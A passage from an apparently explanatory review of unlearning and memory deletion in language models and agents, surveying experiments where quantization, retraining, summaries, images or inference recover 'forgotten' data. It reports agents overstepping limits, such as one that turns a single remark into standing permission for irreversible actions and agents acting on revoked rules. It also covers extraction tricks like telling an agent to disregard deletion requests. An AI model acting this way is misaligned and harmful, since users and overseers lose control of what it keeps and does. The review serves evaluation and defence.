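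A failed relearning test is also stronger evidence than a passed one, because a method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might still pass. To check that their test could find hidden facts, Deeb and Roger trained the birthdays into the first half of a model's layers and ran the unlearning only on the second half. Accuracy dropped to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

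The other 2024 study recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge without further training. Zhang and colleagues *quantized* unlearned models, which means rounding their weights to a small number of values to save memory. Companies routinely do this to run models on cheaper hardware. With unlearning methods that protect the retain set, the models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before rounding, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. For KL-regularised gradient ascent on the Harry Potter books, the share rose from 13% to about 89%.

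The cause is rounding. With N bits, the gap between neighbouring values is the largest weight divided by 2^(N−1). If the largest weight is 0.8, the gap at 4 bits is 0.1. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.33. Both round to 0.3, so the change disappears. At 8 bits the gap is 0.00625 and the two weights stay distinct. *QUAIL* (2026) notes that, in general, a change of less than half the gap is likely to vanish. Unlearning changes tend to be this small because developers limit them to protect the model's other abilities. The benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues reviewed used learning rates of 0.00001 or less, while the rate in Llama 3 8B's original training peaked at 0.0003.

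Their remedy was to make larger changes, but only in the parts of the model most involved with the forget set. This helped, though the results depended heavily on the settings. More recent methods do better. *KUDA* (2026), which works on representations, showed no consistent recovery of the removed data at 8 or 4 bits, although 4-bit rounding reduced general ability somewhat. Quantization is therefore no longer a reason to dismiss every method, but developers need to test the version of the model they release.

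Relearning has been harder to prevent, and an experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, helps to explain why. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, which they call the oracle, on English only. The oracle represents perfect removal of Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs until the two were nearly indistinguishable. When they trained both on some Korean text, the bilingual model picked up the language much faster than the oracle did. So a model can retain knowledge even when its outputs closely match those of a model that never had it.

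A new model with random weights, trained to copy the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. Copying transfers the teacher's behaviour but not the knowledge hidden in its weights. This suggests suppressing the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary method, then *distilling* the result, which means training a new model to imitate it. Retraining the new model to recover that knowledge is far harder, and in some tests the new model came close to one trained on filtered data from the start.

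Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the old one only partly:

new weights = (1 − a) × suppressed weights + a × b × random noise

Here a sets how much of the old model to destroy, and b sets the strength of the noise. The damaged model is then repaired by training it to imitate the undamaged one. Raising a slows relearning of the removed data but lengthens the repair. At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation. The developers needed to label only 0.01% of the training data, which helps because nobody can label everything in a large training set.

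The results were weaker on a real model, Gemma 2 2B. On questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, the method slowed relearning but lowered general knowledge scores by 4.88% on average, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. The team attributes this to too little repair training, which used data equal to only 0.015% of the original corpus. These experiments removed whole abilities, such as Korean or multiplication, so they leave open whether distillation would reliably remove a single fact, such as one user's door code.

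Other ways to look for hidden knowledge include rephrased questions, prompts that trick the model, repeated sampling and probes of its internal activations. In their survey, Xu and colleagues warn that some of these methods can make a model appear to know things it doesn't. An optimized prompt may extract a sentence the model never learned, so testers need to try the method on such sentences too.

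### Many requests in a row

Users of an agent will ask for deletion at different times, and some methods that handle one request well fail after a few dozen.

In *FIT to Forget*, Xu and colleagues ran up to 300 requests in sequence on models with up to 14 billion weights. They used invented personal details, copyright-style text and harmful text such as rumours. Each score compares the model with a reference that never learned the forget set: 1 means the two perform alike, and 0 means they are far apart in either direction. A wrecked model therefore gets 0 for forgetting, although it has certainly forgotten. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, together with its final score on a set of school mathematics problems:

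| Method | Match on forgotten texts, after 60 and 300 requests | Match on retained texts, after 60 and 300 requests | Mathematics after 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 58.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0% |
| KL-regularised ascent | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0% |
| Gradient difference | 0.01, 0.55 | 0.01, 0.48 | 47.1% |
| NPO | 0.25, 0.12 | 0.28, 0.09 | 50.8% |
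| NPO with a KL term | 0.66, 0.59 | 0.68, 0.60 | 53.0% |
| ALKN | 0.84, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.62 | 57.1% |
| O³ | 0.93, 0.64 | 0.90, 0.63 | not tested |
| FIT | 0.90, 0.73 | 0.88, 0.71 | 57.0% |

Gradient ascent had ruined the model by the sixtieth request, even with a KL term. Gradient difference improved on this model, but on the larger Qwen3 14B its match on forgotten texts fell from 0.87 to 0.52. The last three methods were designed for repeated requests and clearly did better, but on this model they all drifted away from the reference.

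*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026), which introduced ALKN, compares removing several sets of data one after another with removing each from a fresh copy of the model. At similar levels of forgetting, removing them in sequence damaged the model more, and the damage grew with each removal. The paper calls this cascading degradation. It also proves that one removal can make the next related removal change the weights more than it otherwise would.

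Part of the reason is that removal requests resemble each other. If a hundred people ask a model to forget messages of the form "my door code is ...", each removal also makes the model less likely to produce the words those messages share, until it can hardly use them.

FIT counters this by skipping passages similar to ones it has already removed, unless leaving them out noticeably changes the loss. It also chooses a harsher or gentler loss for each request and updates only the quarter of the layers that matter most to that request. Choosing the loss for each request mattered most. Without this choice, the match on forgotten texts after 300 requests fell to 0.14, and the mathematics score fell to 14%. Skipping is harder to defend to the person who made the request, because it relies on an estimate that the skipped passage contained nothing private.

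A model can also relearn removed content when more data is removed later. In *Forgetting-MarI* (2025), this tended to happen with KL-regularised ascent, while models unlearned with gradient difference lost general language ability. The paper's own method avoided both problems. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method stayed close to a retrained model on the forgotten authors in TOFU through five rounds of removal, each covering 80 question-and-answer pairs.

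If an agent keeps learning, each new round of training might also accidentally restore what was removed. Xu and colleagues tested a similar situation by training unlearned models on retained text, on unrelated text and on a mixture, but never on the forgotten material. FIT did best on the mixture and was competitive on the other two. These results are encouraging, but a few rounds of extra training are a much milder test than Cursor's constant retraining.

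The numbers are also small for a popular product. If one in 10,000 of a product's million users asks for a deletion each day, developers receive 300 requests in three days. *ICCU* (2026) describes updating a model for each request as impractical and assumes that developers will collect requests and process them in rounds. This reduces the number of updates but causes the same delay as batching in SISA.

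### What else the model loses

A model can lose knowledge related to what it was made to forget while its general test scores stay high. Lee, Foote and colleagues made a model unlearn multiplication and division while trying to keep addition and subtraction. With RMU, the model ended up at 62% on the arithmetic it was meant to keep. Another method, which makes the model's predictions on the data to be forgotten as uncertain as possible, left it at 80% and also removed more of the multiplication. Xu and colleagues add in their survey that fixed test sets can miss such damage, and that tests which search for gaps as they go have found "knowledge holes" elsewhere. An agent made to forget Alice's old address might similarly lose the route to her office.

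NPO doesn't specify what the model should say in place of a removed fact, as *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes, and neither do the other losses above. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) found that models trained with older methods mostly produced nonsense when asked about forgotten TOFU authors. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied gradient difference, KL-regularised ascent and NPO to two newer models, which replaced the removed facts with made-up ones instead of declining to answer. This is more dangerous than nonsense because the user gets no warning when an agent confidently gives the courier a wrong door code.

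A model that makes things up after unlearning may still have unlearned successfully. Unlearning aims to reproduce a model retrained without the data, and that model might also invent a birthplace for an author it had never heard of. Liu points out that nobody knows what a retrained model would say about many subjects, and that it might be "confidently wrong". Matching the retrained model is therefore a different goal from being safe to use, and a developer who wants a safe model has to train it to say that it doesn't know.

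Some evidence suggests that removal can change behaviour unrelated to its target. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random direction with one that represents truthfulness inside the model. Two models then lost hazardous knowledge and also became more truthful on unrelated questions. That side effect was welcome, but a different direction could change a model's general behaviour for the worse. The survey by Xu and colleagues cites work in which narrow removal induced misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour beyond the removed subject. It also describes how crafted deletion requests can stop a model from refusing dangerous tasks. There is less evidence for these effects than for unintended loss of knowledge, but they matter for any agent that accepts deletion requests from the public, since some requesters will be hostile.

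### When hiding is enough

Some researchers think these tests are too strict. *CURaTE* (2026) argues that the goal is often just to stop a model from giving out certain information, quickly and without harming anything else. Its method adds almost no work per request, and performance declines very little as requests accumulate. Liu accepts looser standards for correcting a model's mistakes than for returning someone's data, because people already use models that are only "sufficiently safe". Even Deeb and Roger concede that safety doesn't strictly require removing information from the weights if the information is hard enough to extract.

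Blocking information from an agent's output, without removing it from the weights, is probably enough for many requests. If Alice wants her agent to stop using an outdated job title, it makes no difference to her whether the old title remains in the weights. Blocking also avoids the damage that builds up when developers edit the same weights hundreds of times. An approximate removal method may also be enough, since Alice is unlikely to notice if the model differs slightly from a retrained one.

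Even when a request only calls for suppressing information, the suppression needs to be tested again after compression and further training. In a 2024 experiment, compressing a model by quantization restored most of the hidden knowledge, although no one was trying to extract it.

The argument is weakest on privacy. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that methods which act only while the model is running preserve its general ability but may leave the knowledge intact. Anyone who obtains the weights, or has the company's permission to fine-tune the model, can then try to recover that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also object that some of these methods have to keep a record of what to block, so the company still holds the data that Alice asked it to delete.

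A company could both block the information immediately and leave it out the next time it retrains. Liu suggests batching deletion requests for retraining, since many developers already retrain regularly to keep their models up to date. After retraining, the company could delete its record of what to block, provided it has removed Alice's data from every training set.

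## Experiments on deleting records from an agent's memory

Experiments from 2026 show that agents can often still produce information that has been deleted from their text memory. Deleting from this memory looks much easier than removing information from a model's weights, because software can find and erase separate records. But sometimes a summary still contains a copy of the deleted information. In other cases no copy is left, but the model can work the information out from the remaining records. It is then unclear how much a user who says "forget that" wants the agent to delete.

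### Copies in summaries

In a June 2026 experiment, researchers planted made-up secrets, called canaries, in long chat histories and then tried to extract them from an agent's memory. Summaries protected the canaries somewhat. With the model Gemma 3 12B and 500 histories, extraction succeeded 83% of the time when the agent stored raw conversations and 30% when it stored only key facts. Storing only key facts lowered a lenient score for how well the agent remembered useful things about the user only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.55.

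The summaries also made deletion less reliable. When the researchers deleted only the raw records, they could still recover a canary from the summaries in about a fifth of cases, with both Gemma and GPT-4o-mini. Summarizing again roughly halved that share. It fell to zero only when they purged every layer of the memory or replaced every occurrence of the canary with a placeholder.

The deletion tests used only 50 histories per model, so a fifth is just ten cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. The rate also depends on what the summarizing model keeps.

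### Comparison with an agent that never knew

An agent that gives the right answer after a record is deleted might have guessed it. To rule this out, *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) uses two versions of each agent. One receives a message containing an invented secret code, and the other receives a harmless message. Both then summarize their records, the software deletes the message, and a tester asks each agent for the code.

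With the model Qwen2.5 7B, a single direct question recovered the secret in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 that used new kinds of secrets and new wording. Agents that had never received the secret never produced it. Agents that kept raw records but wrote no summary leaked nothing after the deletion, so the leak came from the summary. Further questions hardly helped, as 3,081 of the 3,088 recoveries across all the questioning strategies, including two that the team trained for the purpose, came from the first question.

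The high rate is unsurprising because the "summary" in this experiment was just all the records joined word for word, so the result doesn't show how often a real summarizer would preserve a secret. It also doesn't show how much the deletion achieved, since Saleh and colleagues didn't test agents that still had the original message. The experiment specified exactly which record to delete, whereas a real user asks in ordinary words. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* tests requests of that kind. The comparison with an agent that never received the secret is still valuable, because testers could use it on real memory systems to trace a leak to a particular message.

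### Secrets stored in parts

A secret can also leak when no complete copy of it exists. Saleh and colleagues made secrets from a region, a word and a number, and stored the three parts in separate records. The rule for joining them was public. Across three models, the agents reconstructed the whole secret in 62% to 99% of cases, although a search of the memory for that secret would have found nothing. Similarly, an agent could work out Alice's door code from one note describing it as her house number followed by two zeros and another giving her house number as 742.

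When the number was missing, no agent recovered the whole secret. But Mistral 7B gave the region and the word in 205 of 208 cases, so a score that counts only complete secrets can miss partial leaks.

Reconstruction was fairly easy because the parts were labelled and the rule was public. In the main experiment, a quarter of the secrets were also spread over several records, but without labels or a public rule, and none of the eight questioning strategies recovered any of those secrets.

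### A leak that scored zero

A mistake in scoring can make a leaking agent appear to have forgotten. In an experiment by Saleh and colleagues, the original instructions told the model to put its answer in an inner field of a structured reply, but the scoring program read an outer field. Mistral 7B and Phi-3 both scored zero, even though the secret appeared in 77 of Mistral's 104 replies and 78 of Phi-3's. After the researchers corrected the instructions, the scores rose to 72% and 75%.

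The same correction lowered Qwen's score from 70% to 62%, so the effect of the format is hard to predict. Testers can guard against this by keeping every full reply and searching it for the secret.

The team also tried a filter that stops an agent from saving a deleted secret again. The filter stores a coded fingerprint of the secret and rejects any new memory that matches it exactly. It blocked every exact match, but the agent had already revealed the secret to the tester in 73.5% of cases, and it revealed the secret again in 68% of fresh sessions because the summary still contained it. Deleting or rebuilding every summary that drew on the message stopped the leak. This requires complete records of which summaries drew on which messages, and Ameur and colleagues show that it can take substantial resources.

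### Secrets that ordinary messages give away

Even deleting every copy isn't enough if other messages imply the secret. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCUT*, give the example of a user whose company has hired a firm called Arden Advisory. The user tells the agent that the firm belongs to the wife of the company's chief financial officer (CFO), and later asks the agent to forget this. The message that states the secret is the *disclosure*. After the agent deletes it, seven ordinary messages remain as *evidence*:

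| Message | Content | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The contract with Arden | The company hired Arden |
| 2 | A note that Ravi, the CFO, hired Arden | The company hired Arden, and Ravi is the CFO |
| 3 | A filing that lists Nina Shah as Arden's sole owner | Nina owns Arden |
| 4 | A letter from Nina as Arden's owner | Nina owns Arden |
| 5 | A dinner that Ravi and his wife Nina are hosting | Ravi and Nina are married |
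| 6 | A table for their wedding anniversary | Ravi and Nina are married |
| 7 | A staff list that names Ravi Shah as CFO | Ravi is the CFO |

To work out the secret, a reader needs all four facts in the right-hand column: that the company hired Arden, that Nina owns Arden, that she is married to Ravi, and that he is the CFO. Messages 2, 3 and 5 together show all of this, and so do messages 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each combination is a *sufficient set*, meaning that it implies the secret but would not if any one message were removed. This example has eight sufficient sets.

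To forget the secret, the agent has to delete the disclosure and at least one message from every sufficient set. If D is the disclosure and X is everything the agent deletes, the condition is

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every sufficient set S

A *cut* is a group of evidence messages that includes at least one from every sufficient set, and the *minimal cut* is the smallest such group. Here, deleting messages 1 and 2 is enough, because nothing then shows that the company hired Arden. Deleting 3 and 4, 5 and 6, or 2 and 7 would also work. Deleting messages 1, 3 and 5 would fail, even though this removes one more message, because the secret can still be inferred from 2, 4 and 6.

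The same problem arises in model weights. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines the smallest set of facts a model must lose so that it can no longer deduce a target fact, and notes that there may be several such sets. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) criticizes the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks for not checking whether a model can reconstruct the target from related knowledge.

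### Native and residual recovery

MemCut contains 456 secrets in 15 invented conversations, which average 2,893 messages each and cover one to three months. The researchers designed every secret and its evidence by hand and had a model phrase the dialogue. Each secret has an average of eight evidence messages, spread over eight sessions, and about 16 sufficient sets. The minimal cut for a secret averages three messages and never exceeds five.

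Zhang and colleagues measure what survives a deletion in two ways. *Native recovery* is how often the agent answers a question about the secret correctly after searching its own memory. *Residual recovery* is how often the same model answers correctly when it directly receives every remaining memory that came from the disclosure or the evidence. The two can differ widely, because an agent may fail to answer only because its search missed messages that another search would find. The *hidden-risk share* expresses the gap:

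hidden-risk share = (residual recovery − native recovery) / residual recovery

If residual recovery is 40% and native recovery is 10%, the hidden-risk share is 75%. A tester who only questions the agent would then miss at least three quarters of the secrets that can still be recovered from its memory.

The team compared three ways of deleting:

1. Delete the disclosure and everything derived from it.
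2. In addition, search the memory with the user's request, take the 20 best matches as candidates, and delete the top ten.
3. In addition to the disclosure, delete ten of the same 20 candidates, but let a language model choose them.

Ten deletions are at least twice as many as removing any of the secrets requires. The table gives the results of the first and third methods for five memory designs, as ranges over four models.

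| Memory design | Native, disclosure deleted | Residual, disclosure deleted | Native, ten more deleted | Residual, ten more deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw messages, searched one by one | 57–60% | 96–99% | 8–11% | 41–46% |
| Raw messages, searched by session | 17–29% | 97–99% | 4–11% | 54–64% |
| MemoryBank: raw messages and daily summaries | 40–44% | 93–99% | 13–17% | 72–76% |
| Nemori: messages rewritten as narratives | 53–65% | 85–94% | 25–33% | 52–57% |
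| LightMem: merged summaries without raw text | 63–77% | 89–94% | 20–23% | 39–43% |

Before any deletion, residual recovery was 94% to 100%. Deleting the disclosure therefore made the agents answer far fewer questions but hardly changed what someone could learn from their memories. The ten further deletions helped more, but the hidden share of the remaining risk ended higher than it started in all 20 combinations of design and model. Summaries can't be the main cause, since much of the risk also remained in the two designs that store only raw messages.

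Residual recovery is a demanding test of deletion because it gives the model exactly the messages that matter, which an intruder would have to find among thousands. The model also chooses from four answers, so it only has to recognize the secret. However, it can decline to answer, and in control tests it recovered nothing from the question alone or from the single most useful evidence message. An intruder may also have little trouble finding the messages, since the conversations average 116,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which many current models can read at once.

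### Why the right messages were not candidates

Most of the failures began with the search for candidates, which ranks messages by their similarity to the user's request. In most designs, the 20 candidates contained only about half of the evidence of a secret.

In the Arden example, the request was "Forget that the firm we hired belongs to our CFO's wife". The contract ranked 3rd and the ownership filing 14th, but the other five evidence messages ranked between 22nd and 141st. Irrelevant messages that shared words with the request, such as a booking at the Arden Hotel and a note about a different Nina, ranked above those five. The staff list ranked last among the evidence messages because it mentions neither a firm nor a wife.

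With 20 candidates, the language model deleted the contract and the filing, which were the only evidence among them. The secret could still be worked out, because message 2 showed that the company had hired Arden and message 4 showed who owned the company. With 30 candidates, the model could have made the secret impossible to work out by also deleting message 2, but it kept that message, which reads like a routine record of a hire. With 50 candidates, it finally deleted both messages about the marriage, and the secret could no longer be worked out.

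In a test on 144 secrets, widening the search also helped more than deleting more messages. With one model and raw messages searched one by one, deleting ten of 20 candidates left 52% of the secrets recoverable. Deleting all 20 left 51% recoverable and removed about ten more irrelevant messages per secret. Deleting ten of 60 candidates left 40% recoverable and removed slightly fewer irrelevant messages than deleting ten of 20.

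Secrets that link several people or firms, like the one about Arden, were the hardest to remove. They have the smallest cuts, averaging 2.7 messages, but 72% of them remained recoverable after the guided deletions (averaged over the four designs other than search by session). Only 24% of secrets that combine several values, such as a debt made up of separate payments, remained recoverable. The evidence for a linked secret contains the right names but shares few other words with the request. An agent might find more of it by following names from one message to the next, but Zhang and colleagues have not tested this.

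The deletion methods also made poor use of the evidence they found. Each evidence message they removed lowered residual recovery by about 13 percentage points on average. At that rate, they would have to remove nearly all eight to reach zero, although removing three well-chosen ones is usually enough. This suggests that the methods selected messages that looked related to the secret, rather than a combination that would break every sufficient set. Breaking most of the sets doesn't help much, because a single intact one still reveals the secret. With 60 candidates, in two of the designs, the guided deletions broke 92% to 93% of the sufficient sets, but 31% to 40% of the secrets remained recoverable.

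The benchmark deliberately includes evidence for these secrets, and nobody knows how often real conversations contain as much. It also doesn't measure what the user loses when messages are deleted. In the Arden example, each minimal cut removes two messages, but losing a contract could matter far more than losing a restaurant booking.

### Photographs and related notes

Images can reveal a deleted fact even when a search of the remaining text finds nothing. In *MEMLEAK*, Wang and Zhang (2026) invented 38 people and generated images to illustrate facts about them. They then deleted 300 of these facts and asked a model what it could infer from the images.

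When the system deleted a fact's text but kept the images attached to it, the model recovered 48.7% of the facts. Deleting those images as well reduced this to 12.0%, and the remaining leaks came from images attached to other facts about the same person. A second check by a model then flagged images that seemed related to the deleted fact, and removing them reduced recovery to 2.0%.

In the control runs, the model recovered nothing without images and produced one apparent leak in 300 with images of unrelated people. With stock photographs instead of generated images, the leak rate was 10.6%, close to the original 12.0%. The final 2.0% may overstate what was left, because only one of the six leaks after the last step was among the 36 found earlier. Wang and Zhang attribute the five new ones to inconsistent judging or to the removal of distracting images.

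The last step flagged 381 of the 1,812 images it examined (21%). The dataset contains only 536 images, so the 1,812 must count the same image again for each deleted fact. Forgetting one fact therefore flags roughly a fifth of the images, and a user who made several requests could lose much more of the collection.

The remaining notes about a person leaked more than the images did. The model recovered 18.3% of the deleted facts from these notes alone. But 17 of the 36 facts it recovered from images were not recoverable from the notes, so checking only the notes would have missed them.

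The systems looked much safer when they were only asked directly about a deleted fact. In 1,053 direct questions to text-only agents, every system that deleted its records leaked less than 1% of the time. An agent that kept everything and was only instructed not to use the fact leaked 17% of the time.

Some of the leaks in MemLeak are debatable. One deleted fact was that a person "prefers warm tropical waters for diving". The remaining images included a diving watch, a coral reef and a tropical coast, and the model inferred from them a strong preference for marine environments. All three judging models called this a leak. But the remaining notes said that the person lived near Apo Island, snorkelled at weekends and owned a diving watch, so almost anyone who read them would guess the same. The judges' instructions defined a leak as any answer that "reveals, implies, or relies on" the deleted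 fact. In a sample of 100 verdicts, two human annotators agreed with the judges 92% of the time, but this doesn't settle whether the definition is too broad.

### Does a forget request cover what can be inferred?

Wang and Zhang treat any recovery of a deleted fact from the same user's remaining data as a failure to forget. Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, describe the narrower goal of making the fact no easier to infer than before the system stored it.

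Their example is a table of employees. Deleting one person's pay band doesn't hide it if the table still shows the person's job level and everyone else at that level has the same band. But an observer could have inferred the person's pay band this way before anyone entered it, so the narrower goal allows the job level to stay.

The agents in AfterDeleteBench failed by either standard, because agents that were never given the secret never produced it. In MemCut, by contrast, the conversation contains other evidence for the secret, most of it from before the user disclosed it. Deleting the disclosure and everything derived from it may therefore return the agent to roughly the state it was in before the disclosure, which would meet the narrower goal even with residual recovery at 85% to 99%. The diving example is similar, since the person could have stored the same photographs without mentioning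 diving.

The narrower goal seems the better default. A user who wants the agent to forget who owns Arden probably still needs the contract. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that extra deletions can also reveal the secret. Suppose team and job title reveal a person's pay band only when the band is high. If the system deletes the team and title along with the band, an observer who sees the gaps can tell that the person is well paid.

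Preventing an agent from inferring deleted information also takes continuing work, because a later message may supply a fact that the inference needs. The system would therefore need to keep a record of what to forget, as it does for a withdrawn instruction.

The broader goal is still right for some requests. Someone hiding from a violent former partner may still be in danger if the agent can work out their new address from other messages. An agent is also more likely than an ordinary database to make such connections unprompted, and it might tell a colleague something that nobody had yet worked out. In these cases the agent could show the user the related messages and let them choose which to delete, since the smallest set of deletions may include messages they would rather keep. But it would need a better search than those in MemCut, which missed about half of the evidence.

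## Experiments on plain-language requests to forget or take back an instruction

When a user says "forget that" or "stop doing that", the agent has to recognize the request, work out what it covers, change what it has stored, and leave everything else alone.

It is hard to work out what a request covers, partly because the agent may have stored something much broader than what the user said. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks a coding agent to delete a file and says it needn't check first. The agent saves a note that the user prefers action over confirmation, even for irreversible actions. The user later asks it to remove a step that reapplies an access policy. Agents without the note did nothing unsafe in ten runs, and the one the paper quotes asked for confirmation first. The agent that saved the note has turned a remark about one file into a standing permission, which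 the user can't take back without first finding out that it exists.

### Six kinds of request

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* introduces the BEMULA benchmark. The researchers invented 50 people with about 60 facts each and had language models write a long series of chat sessions between each person and an assistant. The benchmark contains 746 sessions and 135 requests to forget something, which range from blunt commands to hints that avoid words like "delete".

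| Type of request | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 32 | Forget a medical examination in December 2024 |
| Several facts | 23 | Forget both a study plan and a cycling route |
| A whole category | 26 | Forget everything about the user's finances |
| An inference | 13 | Forget how long the user has lived at their address, which they never stated |
| A period of time | 20 | Forget everything from around June 2024 |
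| A replacement | 21 | Forget a taste for Thai food and remember Italian instead |

Each dialogue also has a second version in which small talk replaces the requests. An agent gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it can recall that fact in the version without the request. Otherwise, an agent that never stored anything would get a perfect score.

The 1,742 questions test whether the agent stored the fact, whether it still gives the fact after the request, whether it kept three unrelated facts, whether it can learn a new fact of the same kind, and whether any of five tricks can extract the original fact. One trick is to tell the agent to disregard earlier requests to forget.

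An agent passes a request only if it answers every question about it correctly. No system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none. This measure is very strict, because a request about a single fact involves 11 questions, and an agent with an independent 90% chance of answering each one correctly would pass only 31% of such requests. But the separate scores are low too. The table gives them as percentages, first with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model for all of the system's work and then with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

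| System | What it can do with a forget request | Forgot the target | Kept other facts | Resisted tricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Follow it as an instruction; the text stays in the prompt | 26.8, 53.6 | 73.3, 46.0 | 27.6, 32.9 |
| Naive RAG | Store it like any other message | 14.7, 12.5 | 67.3, 64.7 | 12.9, 11.8 |
| LangMem | Delete notes that it retrieves at that moment | 37.9, 40.6 | 20.0, 74.0 | 25.6, 35.7 |
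| Mem0 | Update or delete facts similar to the new message | 8.5, 17.0 | 80.0, 86.7 | 4.7, 12.6 |
| A-MEM | Rewrite related notes, but not delete them | 33.0, 29.5 | 59.3, 54.0 | 24.7, 21.2 |
| LightMem | Nothing until a later offline update | 17.9, 12.9 | 88.0, 94.0 | 18.0, 10.4 |
| SimpleMem | Summarize it with the messages around it; older notes stay | 16.1, 17.9 | 82.7, 84.7 | 18.7, 20.0 |

In most of these systems, the request never changes the stored fact. Naive RAG, which just searches raw messages, saves "forget my address" and keeps the address too. Mem0 can delete facts but rarely did, and its wrong answers usually repeated, word for word, the value the user had asked it to forget.

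LangMem is the only system in the benchmark with a working way to delete notes during a conversation, and the researchers had to switch it on. With GPT-5.6 Luna, LangMem forgot 37.9% of the targets but kept only 20.0% of the unrelated facts. With DeepSeek, it forgot 40.6% and kept 74.0%. The model that decides what to store and delete therefore matters as much as the memory design. Poor storage, rather than careless deletion, probably caused some of the loss with GPT-5.6 Luna, because even without a request to forget, LangMem recalled only 50.4% of the target facts, against 92.0% with DeepSeek. But it also deleted facts that nobody had asked it to delete, such as the user's street address.

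LangMem also did worse in longer conversations. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it forgot 66.7% of the targets in the shortest fifth of the conversations and 21.9% in the longest fifth.

DeepSeek failed differently when it was given the full transcript. It forgot more targets than it did with any memory system, but it also lost unrelated facts. In 66 of the 81 cases where it lost one, it answered that it didn't have the information. A user who asked it to forget one address might find that it also refused to discuss their work schedule.

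When asked to replace a value, every system gave the new one at least 61.9% of the time with the two stronger models. But the old value often stayed in memory, and no system resisted more than 30.5% of the attempts to extract it. Requests about a category or a period were the hardest, because the agent has to find many separate entries. Only LangMem and the full transcript ever forgot more than 30% of those targets. Most requests about a single fact failed as well. A-MEM did best among the memory systems, forgetting 46.2% of single facts and 52.0% of facts in groups with GPT-5.6 Luna, while Mem0 forgot no single facts with that model.

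The scores for resisting tricks are slightly too low, because a trick counts as resisted only if it works in the version without the deletion request. They still show where each design is weak. Telling the agent to disregard deletion requests worked best against the full transcript, where GPT-5.6 Luna resisted only 9.7% of these attempts. Systems that had kept the fact in their notes revealed it when asked plain indirect questions.

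An older experiment helps explain why instructions to forget are so fragile. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) trained models to forget on instruction and found that they still computed the correct answer in their middle layers and dropped it only at the last one. Removing the text from the prompt avoids this problem. When the software in *RAMPART* (2026) removed a tool's description from the context, the model did not call the tool or mention its name.

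BEMULA tests how memory software responds to ordinary messages, and the researchers never called a delete function themselves. A developer could get better results by giving the model a delete tool and a good search, though the search would probably remain the weak point, as it was in MemCut.

### Facts that later messages replace

People often change a fact without asking the agent to forget the old one. Someone who says they have moved, for example, expects the agent to stop using the previous address. LongMemEval, a widely used memory benchmark, and MemoryAgentBench both test this kind of update. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) describes MemoryAgentBench's version as a test of single facts that newer ones supersede. Both benchmarks check whether the agent gives the latest value, but *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* points out that neither checks whether the old value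 is gone. An agent could therefore do well on both and still reveal the old address to anyone who asked where the user used to live.

Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, test longer histories. Their benchmark, Memora, simulates up to three months of conversation, with an average of about 15 changes or deletions behind each question in the longest version. LongMemEval has at most two. Memora also penalizes answers that use outdated information:

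score = max(0, P − λ × (1 − F))

P is the share of the required current facts that the answer includes, and F is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out. The weight λ is the share of checklist items that are outdated facts. Suppose a good answer must include four current facts and leave out two outdated ones. An answer with three of the current facts and one of the outdated ones scores 0.75 − ⅓ × 0.5, or 0.58. The penalty is fairly mild, since an answer that includes all six facts still scores 0.67 even if it contradicts itself.

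Uddin and colleagues tested six memory agents. The penalty took away 12% of the points the agents had earned for current facts when the conversations covered one week, and 29% when they covered three months, so the agents relied more on outdated information as their memories grew. The agents used GPT-4o mini, now an old model, so their absolute scores matter less than this trend.

The researchers examined 25 bad recommendations from the best agent and attributed 16 to outdated preferences that it should have dropped from memory. In one case, a user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the agent recommended a historical biography.

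*Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* introduced ICF-Bench, a set of about 2,000 dialogues in which a model has to ignore some of the earlier messages and use the rest. Models did well with nothing to ignore but much worse when they had to ignore some messages, and models with stronger memories were not better at forgetting.

### Revoked rules in agents that act

An agent with tools can do harm by acting on a rule that no longer applies. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested this in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* with five memory systems and nine models. In each of nine scenarios, the memory received an old rule that allowed something harmful and a newer one that prohibited it. One old rule let a company send personal data to outside vendors. The agent then got an ordinary question, searched its memory and chose between a safe and an unsafe action.

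Several of these systems don't delete an outdated fact. They mark it as no longer valid, so that people can still look up what used to be true. The mark often had no effect:

- Graphiti returned the revoked rule by default, and so did mem0 when the researchers turned on an option to include expired records. The revoked rule ranked above its replacement in every scenario, and agents chose the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials.
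- Zep also returned revoked rules, but it didn't tell the application which ones they were.
- When the change arrived as ordinary text, mem0, langmem and cognee stored both rules and never recorded that one had replaced the other. Graphiti recorded it in four of nine scenarios and Zep in six.

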